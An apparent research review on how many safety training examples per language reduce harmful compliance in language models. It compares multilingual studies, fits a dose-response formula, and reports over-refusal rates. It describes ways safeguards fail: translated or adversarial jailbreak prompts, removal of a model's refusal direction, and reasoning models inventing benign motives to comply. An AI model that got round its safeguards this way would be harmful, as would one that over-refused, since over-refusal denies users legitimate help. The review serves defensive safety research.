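# How many safety examples per language a model needs before harmful compliance stops falling

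## Counting safety examples and reading a dose-response curve

Developers train large language models to decline requests for dangerous or abusive material, mostly using examples in English. The refusals do not carry over evenly to other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and on versions of them in 59 other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers in English but answered 13.7% of the translated requests harmfully. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, however, did worse in English, with 13.0% harmful answers compared with 5.3% in translation.

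Developers can add safety examples in the weaker languages. How many they need is a dose-response question, like those pharmacologists ask about drugs. Here the dose is the number of safety examples in a language, and the response is the share of harmful requests that the model still answers.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the safety example

In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next word, which is how it learns languages. It learns safe behaviour mostly in later fine-tuning. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the gap in safety between languages to a mismatch between the two stages, since pretraining covers many languages while safety training concentrates on English.

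Two fine-tuning methods recur in this research. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a request and a finished answer, and makes each word of that answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pair of answers to the same request, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often run one after the other. Neuwinger and colleagues first applied SFT to a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had produced.

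A safety example is a training example that pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, made 2,000 of them from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. One pairs a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house with an apology and a reminder to respect the law. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, all in English, and a few hundred already had a large effect. For DPO, each example also includes a rejected harmful answer. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, got the rejected answers from a copy of Llama-3.1-70B whose safety mechanism other developers had disabled.

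The dose is the number of safety examples in one language. In their largest training run, Krasnodębska and colleagues used 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages, 34,668 in total, so the Latvian dose was 2,889. In a run on English pairs alone, the Latvian dose was zero. Latvian was then a held-out language, tested but absent from the safety training, and any change in the model's Latvian answers was transfer from English. Helpful answers to harmless requests do not count towards the dose, although developers include them to limit over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

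### What "low-resource" covers

A low-resource language has little text available for pretraining, but researchers use different cutoffs. Deng and colleagues set theirs at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. Bengali is below that cutoff despite having about 285 million native speakers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses the same archive and counts every language above 1% as high-resource, including Polish. Krasnodębska and colleagues, however, classify Polish as low-resource, along with Slovenian and Latvian.

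Other definitions are not based on web text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine-translation project, called a language low-resource if it had fewer than a million publicly available translated sentence pairs, and 150 of its 200 languages qualified. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found little agreement on the term. Some papers define it by data, others by the number of speakers or the lack of software tools. A result for "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Polish or Yoruba, and a result for Polish is weak evidence about Yoruba.

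### The harmful-compliance rate and its denominator

The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The rate is harder to interpret in languages the model knows poorly, because the model often neither complies nor refuses. For example, it may repeat the prompt or write about an unrelated subject.

Deng and colleagues divide the unsafe answers by all answers, including irrelevant ones. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) leave out irrelevant answers and divide the harmful answers by the sum of harmful answers and refusals. For GPT-4 in Hausa, they report a harmful rate of 32%, with 76% of the answers relevant to the request. Out of 100 Hausa requests, then, about 24 drew irrelevant answers, 24 drew harmful ones and 52 drew refusals. Including the irrelevant answers in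 the total would lower the harmful rate from 32% to about 24%.

The choice of denominator can change which language looks worse. In the same test, 28% of the relevant answers in Kamba, a Kenyan language, were harmful, against 27% in Urdu. But only 65% of the Kamba answers were relevant, against 72% in Urdu, so the order reverses when harmful answers are counted over all requests, with about 18% for Kamba and 19% for Urdu. In the high-resource languages at least 98% of answers were relevant, so the denominator hardly matters there.

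The choice of denominator matters more once the dose varies, because fine-tuning can change the number of irrelevant answers. Suppose further training turned all 24 irrelevant Hausa answers into refusals and changed nothing else. The rate that Shen and colleagues use would fall from 32% to 24%, although the model would still give as many harmful answers. Dividing by all harmful requests is better for a dose-response curve because that denominator stays fixed as the dose rises, though it also lowers the rate when a model merely fails to understand a request.

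### A curve with three parameters

Imagine that developers train the same model many times over, each time with a different dose in one language, and plot the harmful-compliance rate against the dose. The curve begins at the starting rate, which is the rate before the model has seen any safety example in that language. (Transfer from English may already have lowered it.) It ends near the floor, the rate at which further examples stop helping. A simple formula connects the two:

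rate(n) = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n/k)

Here n is the dose, the number of safety examples, and k sets how slowly the rate falls as examples are added. With no examples, the exponential term equals 1 and the rate is at its starting value. After k examples, 37% of the gap between the starting rate and the floor remains. This drops to 14% after 2k examples and about 5% after 3k.

Under this formula the rate never quite reaches the floor, so a saturation point needs a margin. Call the margin e, in percentage points (it has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). The rate is within e of the floor once

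(start − floor) × exp(−n/k) = e

and solving for n gives the saturation point:

n = k × ln((start − floor)/e)

The formula is an aid to thought, and nobody has established it as a law of safety training. It has a long history elsewhere. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the same equation as the usual description of learning by repetition, and derives it from a simple model in which a learner meets K equally common situations and masters each one the first time it comes up. After t encounters, the share not yet mastered is roughly exp(−t/K). On this reading, k would be the number of distinct kinds of harmful request that a model has to see. That is too literal, because a language model can learn from one refusal how to treat requests it has never seen. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out generalisation.

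If some situations are common and a long tail of others are rare, the same derivation produces a power law, which falls quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review evidence for both shapes in machine learning, along with cases in which more data made performance worse, and conclude that no universal model exists. Measurement can also change the curve's shape. A harmful-compliance rate is based on yes-or-no verdicts, and Novikov notes that applying a pass mark to a gradual improvement can turn an exponential into an S-shaped curve, so the first few dozen examples might seem to do nothing. He also warns that averaging different curves can create a false plateau, which is a reason to distrust a floor that appears in an average over many languages.

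### Four invented languages

The table applies the formula to four invented languages with a margin of 2 points. For language A, the distance from start to floor is 55 points. Dividing 55 by the margin gives 27.5, the natural logarithm of 27.5 is about 3.31, and multiplying that by 150 gives about 500 examples.

| Language | Start (%) | Floor (%) | k | Saturation point | Rate after 300 examples (%) | Examples needed to reach 10% |
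|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 150 | about 500 | 12.4 | about 360 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 600 | about 1,990 | 38.4 | about 1,440 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 150 | about 380 | 38.4 | never |
| D | 15 | 5 | 150 | about 240 | 6.4 | about 100 |

C and D both saturate earlier than A, but for opposite reasons. D started out well and had little left to learn, while C stopped improving when the model was still answering 37% of harmful requests. Early saturation therefore doesn't indicate success unless the compliance rate at that point is also known, and the last column may be more useful to a developer.

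Testing only two doses can hide a large difference between languages. B and C both start at 60% and fall to 38.4% after 300 examples, so a study that compared only those two doses would find them identical. With 2,000 examples, B would fall to about 7%, but C only to 35%. Estimating the curve's three unknown parameters takes at least three well-separated doses, including zero, even with perfect measurements and the right formula. In practice it takes more, because real test scores are noisy and the formula may be wrong.

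The saturation point also depends on choices unrelated to the language. Halving the margin to 1 point adds about 100 examples for A and over 400 for B. The assumed shape of the curve matters far more. If A's remaining distance shrank in proportion to 1/(1 + n/150), a simple power-law form, its saturation point would be 3,975 instead of 500, with the same start and floor.

### Three hypotheses about low-resource languages

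One hypothesis is that low-resource languages need more examples because a model with a weak grasp of a language, such as Yoruba, learns less from each example in it. Such a language would have a larger k, as language B does, but a floor no worse than that of English. A high starting rate alone would have little effect, because the saturation point depends on it only logarithmically. Raising A's starting rate from 60% to 80% adds fewer than 50 examples.

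The opposite hypothesis is that low-resource languages need fewer examples. Aziz and colleagues tested three open models and found that they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Yet the models' internal activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, along a direction computed from high-resource ones. If a model already internally distinguishes harmful requests but fails to refuse them, a small number of examples might be enough to teach it to refuse. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language to calibrate a method that strengthens or removes this signal while the model is running. With it, the models refused more selectively in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. The method did not change the models' weights,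 so the result motivates the hypothesis but doesn't show that 32 examples are enough for fine-tuning. On the curve, this hypothesis means a small k, since harmful compliance in these languages starts high. Strong transfer from English could also reduce the number of examples needed by lowering the starting rate, as in language D.

The remaining hypothesis is a higher floor, as in language C, where the rate levels off while still high and no realistic number of examples brings it down to the English level. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on translated safety data, saw much less improvement in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and attributed the bottleneck to pretraining. A small improvement at a single dose is equally consistent with a high floor and a large k.

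Different hypotheses can be true of different languages, and some can be true together. A language with a small k and a high floor would need few examples to saturate but would remain poorly protected. A large k and a high floor are the hardest to tell apart. Distinguishing them requires a dose large enough for a slow curve to have come down, which means thousands of examples for a language like B.

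## How many examples English needs

In these hypotheses, "more" and "fewer" examples mean more or fewer than English needs. The usual figure for English, a few hundred, comes from the 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, and later researchers have used it as a default. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for example, cites their result to support using 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000.

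### The experiment behind the figure

Bianchi and colleagues started with three models that had only been pretrained: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. They trained them on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the safe answers, and the researchers reviewed them.

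The models were tested on 100 malicious instructions, 178 instructions to write hateful claims, 40 instructions on controversial subjects such as vaccination, 100 instructions that recommended something physically dangerous, and 100 mostly harmful questions. Another 50 prompts came from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

The researchers trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to score the answers, using conversations that hired workers had rated for harmfulness from 0 to 4. OpenAI's content-moderation tool supplied a second score. The researchers also checked answers by hand and found that LLaMA 7B, without safety examples, answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Harm scores were already lower with 100 examples, and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce harmfulness substantially. Results were similar for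 the other two models, and standard tests of reading and common sense showed no loss of ability with any number of safety examples tested.

Bianchi and colleagues did not estimate a saturation point, which is a stricter standard than a substantial reduction. Their main measure was a mean score, which doesn't show how many answers were harmful. With 500 safety examples, LLaMA 7B averaged 1.22 on the malicious instructions, which could mean that about 30% of its answers scored 4 and the rest 0, or that nearly every answer was mildly objectionable. For the physically dangerous prompts, they counted answers that began with "No" or "I am sorry" as refusals, and these became more common as the number of safety examples increased.

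The researchers stopped at 2,000 examples and did not test adversarial prompts, which disguise or reword a request to get past a refusal. They had converted the original training questions into instructions, and models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions or on an even mix of the two. So even within English, the number of examples needed depends on how closely they match the requests users will make.

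### A finer English curve

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added measurements in the range where harmful compliance falls fastest. They trained the newer LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and drew safety examples from the pool Bianchi and colleagues released. They repeated the random draw ten times for each number of safety examples. The table shows the average share of adversarial prompts that the models answered harmfully, and the mean harm score on a separate set of 700 harmful prompts. The rate with no safety examples is their estimate.

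| Safety examples | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | Fall per 100 examples since the previous dose (points) | Mean harm score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58 | – | 2.37 |
| 50 | 50.7 | about 15 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 24 | 1.84 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23 | 1.48 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 10.5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

If the rate at 1,000 examples is close to the floor, the model came within 2 points of the floor between 350 and 500 examples, and within 1 point between 500 and 1,000. These ranges are similar to those for the invented language A. The true floor could be lower than 7%, since the experiment didn't test more than 1,000 examples.

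The exponential formula fits the later part of this curve better than the beginning. With a floor of 7% and a k of about 155, it predicts a rate of 44% after 50 examples, but the measured rate was 51%. The second and third batches of 50 examples each lowered the rate more than the first did, so a study that tried only 50 examples would underestimate the effect of the next 100. The pass-mark effect that Novikov describes may not fully explain the slow start, because the mean harm score also fell faster after the first 50 examples.

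Pham and colleagues also compared random draws with more careful selection. Their most reliable method kept only refusals of harmful requests and spread them evenly over categories of harm. With 150 examples chosen this way, the rate was 20.4%, which random draws would reach at about 200 examples. With 1,000 examples, the advantage shrank to less than a percentage point. Part of the advantage arises because the pool contains some harmless requests, including one to demonstrate how to cook something. A random draw of 500 examples therefore contains fewer than 500 that are strictly safety examples.

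### More recent models and larger ones

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four newer models that had no earlier safety training (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They combined 1,024 Alpaca instructions with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples from the same pool, after removing prompts unrelated to safety. When the safe answers contained both a refusal and the reasons for it, 256 examples reduced harmful compliance to 0–3% on two sets of direct harmful requests, and 2,048 gave the same range.

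Harmful compliance had already levelled off at the smallest number of safety examples tested, so this experiment gives only an upper limit on how many are needed. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of the 7B model complied with 69% of the harmful requests in one set and 78% in the other. After training on 256 safety examples, the base model complied with 1% of the first set and 0% of the second.

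Bianchi and colleagues left open whether larger models need more safety examples. Kim and Kim also used their standard recipe to train models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights, and harmful compliance was at most 5% in every model. A few hundred examples therefore seem to be enough across that range, although larger models might have needed fewer.

### Teaching refusal and restoring it

In all of these experiments except the comparison with Mistral's own version, researchers taught refusal to models that rarely or never refused harmful requests. Developers often start instead with a model that already refuses them, fine-tune it for some other purpose, and find that it refuses less often. This can happen even when the new training data is harmless.

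In one of their smaller experiments, Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, on the same mixture of general and safety data. With 50 random safety examples, the mean harm score was 2.09 for the base model and 1.28 for the Instruct model. With 100 examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. The Instruct model's score was probably lower before this training, but it also fell more with the second 50 examples, by 35% compared with 14% for the base model.

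A single safety example can restore refusal in a model that has lost it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged several safety-trained models and then tried to repair each by training it for ten passes on one example, which paired a question about bypassing system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Before the damage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.5% of 330 harmful requests. Training on 100 harmful examples raised this to 95.5%, and the single safety example lowered it to 0%. The repair also worked after harmless fine-tuning on database queries, which had raised the rate to 18.5%.

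Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5% after the harmful training, and the repair lowered it to 16.4%, which is better than the original model but far from zero. Additional safety examples improved refusal little and began to reduce performance on the task the researchers had fine-tuned the models for. How often a repaired model still complies therefore seems to depend mainly on how well it refused before the harmful training.

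Zhang and colleagues explain the result through gradients, which determine how a training example changes a model's weights. They compared the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal with those of the average gradient over 256 safety examples. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 is complete overlap. If most refusals change the weights in nearly the same direction, training on one of them ten times can have much of the same effect as training on hundreds.

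This result generalises only within limits. The researchers used an algorithm to select the example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. In a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals reduced harmful compliance from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. The repaired models kept their scores on ordinary tasks, which rules out blanket refusal but not over-refusal of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

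It is unclear which of the two tasks adding a new language resembles, and the English experiments can't settle the question. A model that refuses well in English has already learned the behaviour, and the internal signal that Aziz and colleagues found suggests that adding a language would be closer to restoring refusal. But a repaired model has refused in English before, whereas a model being taught to refuse in Khmer may never have refused anything in that language.

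### Small safety sets for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the training that teaches them to do so often weakens refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied s1.1-7B, a safety-trained Qwen model later trained on 1,000 worked problems in science and mathematics. The original model complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, but s1.1-7B complied with 80.2%. It could still classify the requests as unsafe when asked, but in its working it often invented an innocent motive for the user, for instance that someone asking how to steal credit-card data was a security professional.

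Yong and Bach retrained the model from the same starting point with 50 safety examples added to the 1,000 problems. Harmful compliance was then 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. This prevented the damage instead of repairing it, but 50 examples is again well below a few hundred.

Their 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected from about 41,000 candidates. Each example contains a harmful request, reasoning that applies a written safety policy, and a final answer. Wang and colleagues used STAR-1 to train five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. The average rate of unsafe answers over four test sets fell from 54.6% to 6.7% in the 7-billion-weight model, and from 31.6% to 3.9% in the largest, which has 32 billion weights. These models already refused some requests, so the training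 was somewhere between teaching refusal and restoring it.

Testing only a set of 1,000 examples can't show whether a model needs that many. Yong and Bach's comparison suggests that it needs far fewer, at least for direct requests. Their Llama-based reasoning model complied with 8.1% of harmful requests after training with 50 STAR-1 examples and 7.8% after training with the full set.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether adding more examples helps when their quality stays the same. They used SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 safety examples whose reasoning doesn't refer to explicit policies. The 7-billion-weight model gave 32.9% unsafe answers after training on a random 1,000 of these, 29.4% after training on all 40,000, and 6.7% after training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples. The floor near 30% with SafeChain therefore depended on the data as well as the model, and the same could be true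 when a curve levels off early in a low-resource language.

Large sets can still help when the examples are suitable. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) compared training two R1-imitating models on 40,000 safety examples, some of them adversarial, with training them on 700 selected from that set. They chose the 700 by looking for requests where the model's internal activations pointed to refusal during the reasoning but changed just before the answer. Training on the 700 reduced harmful compliance on direct requests from about 32% to 5% in one model and 3% in the other. The full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1%. The 700 examples therefore gave most of the improvement, but the full set cut the remaining harmful compliance by at least half, which is important for a developer who needs a very low rate.

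### Over-refusal at larger doses

The main argument against adding examples freely is over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA 7B model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, refused or otherwise mishandled more than half of the 50 harmless XSTest prompts. They suspected that the training data held too few harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, while the safety gains shrank.

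Kim and Kim showed that the increase depends heavily on how the safety examples are written. They prepared three versions of each safe answer: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, and the reasons alone. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused with 256 and with 2,048 examples. Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and unnecessary warnings as refusals, so their rates are higher than those in most other studies.

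| Model | Bare refusal (%) | Refusal with reasons (%) | Reasons alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 84 | 61 → 65 | 29 → 30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44 → 59 | 51 → 57 | 25 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 60 | 56 → 58 | 32 → 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 → 80 | 63 → 66 | 35 → 46 |

Over-refusal was already common at 256 examples, when harmful compliance had almost reached its lowest level. Adding more examples did little to reduce harmful compliance on direct requests and somewhat increased over-refusal, especially for Llama trained on bare refusals. Training on reasons alone roughly halved over-refusal in several cases, but it sometimes left a few more harmful answers. For example, with the fewest training examples, Llama's rate on one test set was 6% instead of 2%.

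Reasoning models show the same problem. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), training on STAR-1 raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 36.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. Wang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding up to 915 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, it fell from about 31% to 22%, but unsafe answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. The effects of 1,000 safety examples can therefore vary considerably with the harmless examples that accompany them.

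### Where "a few hundred" still holds

A few hundred examples are still enough to teach a model that lacks refusal to refuse direct English requests, and the newer results suggest that restoring refusal may need fewer. That number is less dependable for adversarial prompts. Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on 256 examples of refusals with reasons, complied with at most 2% of direct requests but with an average of 21% across four harder test sets, several of which were built around attempts to evade refusal.

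More examples of the same kind may not close that gap. After training with 50 STAR-1 examples, Yong and Bach's Llama-based model complied with 24.6% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. After training with all 1,000, it complied with 21.4%. They concluded that the training data needs adversarial examples, and the results of Yin and colleagues support this. Training with their full set of 40,000 examples, which included adversarial ones, reduced compliance on WildJailbreak to between 1% and 2%. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

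The other uncertainty is whether the number of safety examples or their share of the training data matters more. Pham and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions, a share of about 1%, and harmful compliance was still at 14%. In the experiment by Kim and Kim, 256 examples made up 20% of the data, and the rate was close to zero. Pham and colleagues tested with adversarial prompts, while Kim and Kim used direct ones, so the smaller share may explain only part of the difference. Both groups kept the number of general instructions fixed, as Bianchi and colleagues did, so none of these experiments can separate the effect of the count from that of the share. Adding a language to a multilingual training run also changes the share of every other language, so two languages with the same number of safety examples are comparable only if the rest of the mixture is the same.

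## No examples in a language against thousands

Outside English, researchers have seldom varied the number of safety examples as finely as Pham and colleagues did. More often they compare a language that has no safety examples of its own with one that has thousands. Two experiments from 2026 do this on a large scale. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama models to refuse in up to 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models in 44 languages and tested them in those and 16 more.

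Comparing results with no examples in a language to results with thousands can show how far transfer lowers the starting rate and roughly where the rate ends up, but it shows almost nothing about k.

### Removing refusals and training them back

Most open models have already had some safety training, so it is hard to test one that has seen no safety examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore started from copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that had lost most of their refusals. Other developers had made these copies by removing the refusal direction, which is the direction in a model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. Because the original models had been trained to refuse, the experiment is closer to restoring refusal than to teaching it from nothing.

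The training data, RefusEU, has 2,889 DPO pairs per language. Language models wrote the harmful questions directly in each language, covering 14 categories of harm and 10 styles, such as slang and role play. The test uses another 1,400 questions per language in the same categories and styles, so it measures whether a model refuses familiar kinds of request in a language it may not have trained on. Every run went through its data three times.

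The researchers compared four mixtures. In the table, the higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The figures are average harmful-compliance rates in percent.

| Training data | Total pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
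|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two groups had almost the same compliance rate before training, so different starting rates can't explain a gap between them afterward. Individual languages differed much more. Before training, the 8B model complied with 26% of the German requests and 79% of the Polish ones.

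### English alone in the 70B model

English pairs alone removed most of the 70B model's harmful compliance in languages that had no examples. In the lower-resource group the rate fell from 68.7% to 9.1%. But the balanced mixture brought it down to 0.8%, and the average of 9.1% conceals large differences:

| Language (70B model) | Refusals removed (%) | English only (%) | Six higher-resource languages (%) | Balanced (%) |
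|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 70.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 72.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 50.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 57.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Polish had the highest rate before training and the lowest after training on English alone. Adding 2,889 pairs and the rest of the balanced mixture lowered the rate by less than 2 more points for Polish, but by 18 for Slovenian. A high starting rate is therefore a poor guide to which languages need their own examples.

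The balanced run also had twelve times as much data as the English run. Over three passes, the model saw about 104,000 pairs instead of 8,700, so some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than the added languages. The run on six higher-resource languages provides a partial check. It used six times as much data as the English run, still with nothing in Slovenian or Slovak, and the lower-resource average fell from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the six lower-resource languages then doubled the data and brought the average down to 0.8%. This suggests that own-language examples helped beyond adding to the amount of data. A run on 34,668 English pairs would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not include one.

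The balanced run and the run without English are the closest match in volume, differing by only 8% in total data. The 70B model complied with 2.4% of harmful English requests when trained without English examples and 0.0% when trained with them, so safety examples in the 11 other languages were nearly as effective for English as a mix that included English.

Polish had 2,889 pairs in both of these runs, yet the 70B model's Polish rate was 0.6% with English in the mixture and 8.3% without it. Czech and Slovak, closely related to Polish, stayed below 1% in both. Polish may have depended on the English data in some way that Czech did not, but it is at least as likely that the result for one language can change by several points from one run to the next. Krasnodębska and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much. The gaps of 18 points for Slovenian and 13 points for Slovak are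 probably too large to be noise of this kind, but the gaps of 2 to 8 points in the other four languages are each less certain.

### The opposite order in the 8B model

In the 8B model, harmful compliance in the lower-resource group was 3.3% after training on English alone and 6.0% after balanced training. Averaged over all 12 languages, the balanced mixture had the highest rate of the four, at 3.5%, against 2.1% to 3.2% for the others. The figures published by Krasnodębska and colleagues show balanced training giving the lowest rates only for the 70B model, although the researchers write that it did so for both model sizes. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, repeats their claim on the project's web page.

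The balanced mixture also did no better than the English-only one on two tests of the 8B model that measure toxic output rather than compliance with harmful requests. On RTP-LX, the model produced toxic output in 1.0% of cases after English-only training and 2.2% after balanced training. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the rate was 3.0% with either mixture.

The differences for Latvian and Slovak are smaller than the unexplained jump in Polish, so they are weak evidence that examples in those languages do harm. The paper also gives two different Polish rates for the same unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2.3% in one table and 13.2% in another, so small gaps between its figures mean little. A safer conclusion is that once the 8B model had 2,889 English pairs, the extra 31,779 pairs in other languages brought no visible benefit on this test.

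Training on English pairs also made the 8B model comply less often in Slovenian and Latvian than it had before its refusals were removed. The unmodified model complied with 33.7% of Slovenian requests and 34.6% of Latvian ones. After someone removed its refusals and the researchers trained it on English pairs, it complied with 2.1% and 6.2%. This may be partly because the English pairs covered the same categories and styles as the test. However, the 70B model had the same advantage, and after English-only training it still complied with about twice as many requests in the lower-resource group as the unmodified 70B model, which complied with 4.4%.

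### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages alone. Including the English run, this gives 12 models trained on 2,889 pairs each, which removes the problem of unequal totals. For each lower-resource language, the table compares the model trained on that language with the model trained on English and with each of the other ten models.

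| Language tested (8B model) | Refusals removed (%) | Trained on this language (%) | Trained on English (%) | Average of ten other single-language runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 79.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 18.8 |

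In four of the six languages, English pairs worked slightly better than pairs in the language itself. With this number of pairs and this model, Latvian pairs helped in Latvian no more than English pairs did. Pairs in most other languages helped much less.

The language of the training examples made a large difference to harmful compliance in the other 11 languages. Training on English pairs left an average rate of 2.7% in those languages, compared with 3.7% for French, 16.0% for Lithuanian and 22.0% for Latvian. Transfer also depended on direction. The model trained on English complied with 6% of harmful Latvian requests, while the model trained on Latvian complied with 35% of harmful English ones.

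The Latvian pairs may have been weaker. A reviewer checked 100 pairs in each language through machine translation and found that the rejected answer was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. A pair with a harmless rejected answer is less useful for DPO training. Weaker pairs can't be the whole explanation, because French also scored 63 and was the second-best source of transfer.

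Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, citing Polish with Czech and Spanish with Portuguese. The figures partly support this. The model trained on Spanish complied with 1.9% of Portuguese requests, and the model trained on Portuguese with 2.1% of Spanish ones. But choosing a strong source language mattered more than relatedness. French pairs lowered the Czech rate to 1.9%, while pairs in Slovak, Czech's closest relative, lowered it only to 4.6%. Latvian pairs left the Lithuanian rate at 18%, although the two are the only Baltic languages in the set.

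### Refusals in another language

After training on English pairs, the 8B model often refused in a language other than the user's. It answered Slovak questions in Slovak only 23% of the time, Czech questions in Czech 41%, and Slovenian questions in Slovenian 44%. Before training, it answered in the language of the question 84% of the time in the lower-resource group. A refusal in another language counts as safe, but a user who knows only Slovak may not understand it. The 70B model stayed in the user's language at least 99% of the time after the same training.

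Switching languages may be part of how the 8B model transferred its refusals. Perhaps switching to English, where it had learned to refuse, was easier for the model than refusing in Slovak. The single-language runs offer some support for this. The models trained on French, English and German complied with only 2% to 4% of harmful Slovak requests and answered in Slovak at most 23% of the time. The models trained on Italian and Portuguese answered in Slovak 79% and 71% of the time and complied with about a quarter of the requests. The 70B model also fits the pattern. After English-only training, it answered almost everything in Slovak and complied with 13.5% of the requests.

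Other runs don't fit this explanation. The model trained on Lithuanian hardly ever answered in Slovak and still complied with 12% of Slovak requests. The 8B model answered Polish questions in Polish 76% of the time after English-only training and 80% after balanced training, but its compliance rates were 2.0% and 5.8%, respectively. Language switching may explain some of the small model's good results, but the rest remain unexplained. If a developer required answers in the user's language, transfer from English might protect less than the 8B figures suggest. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn of this risk for small models.

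### Training in 44 languages

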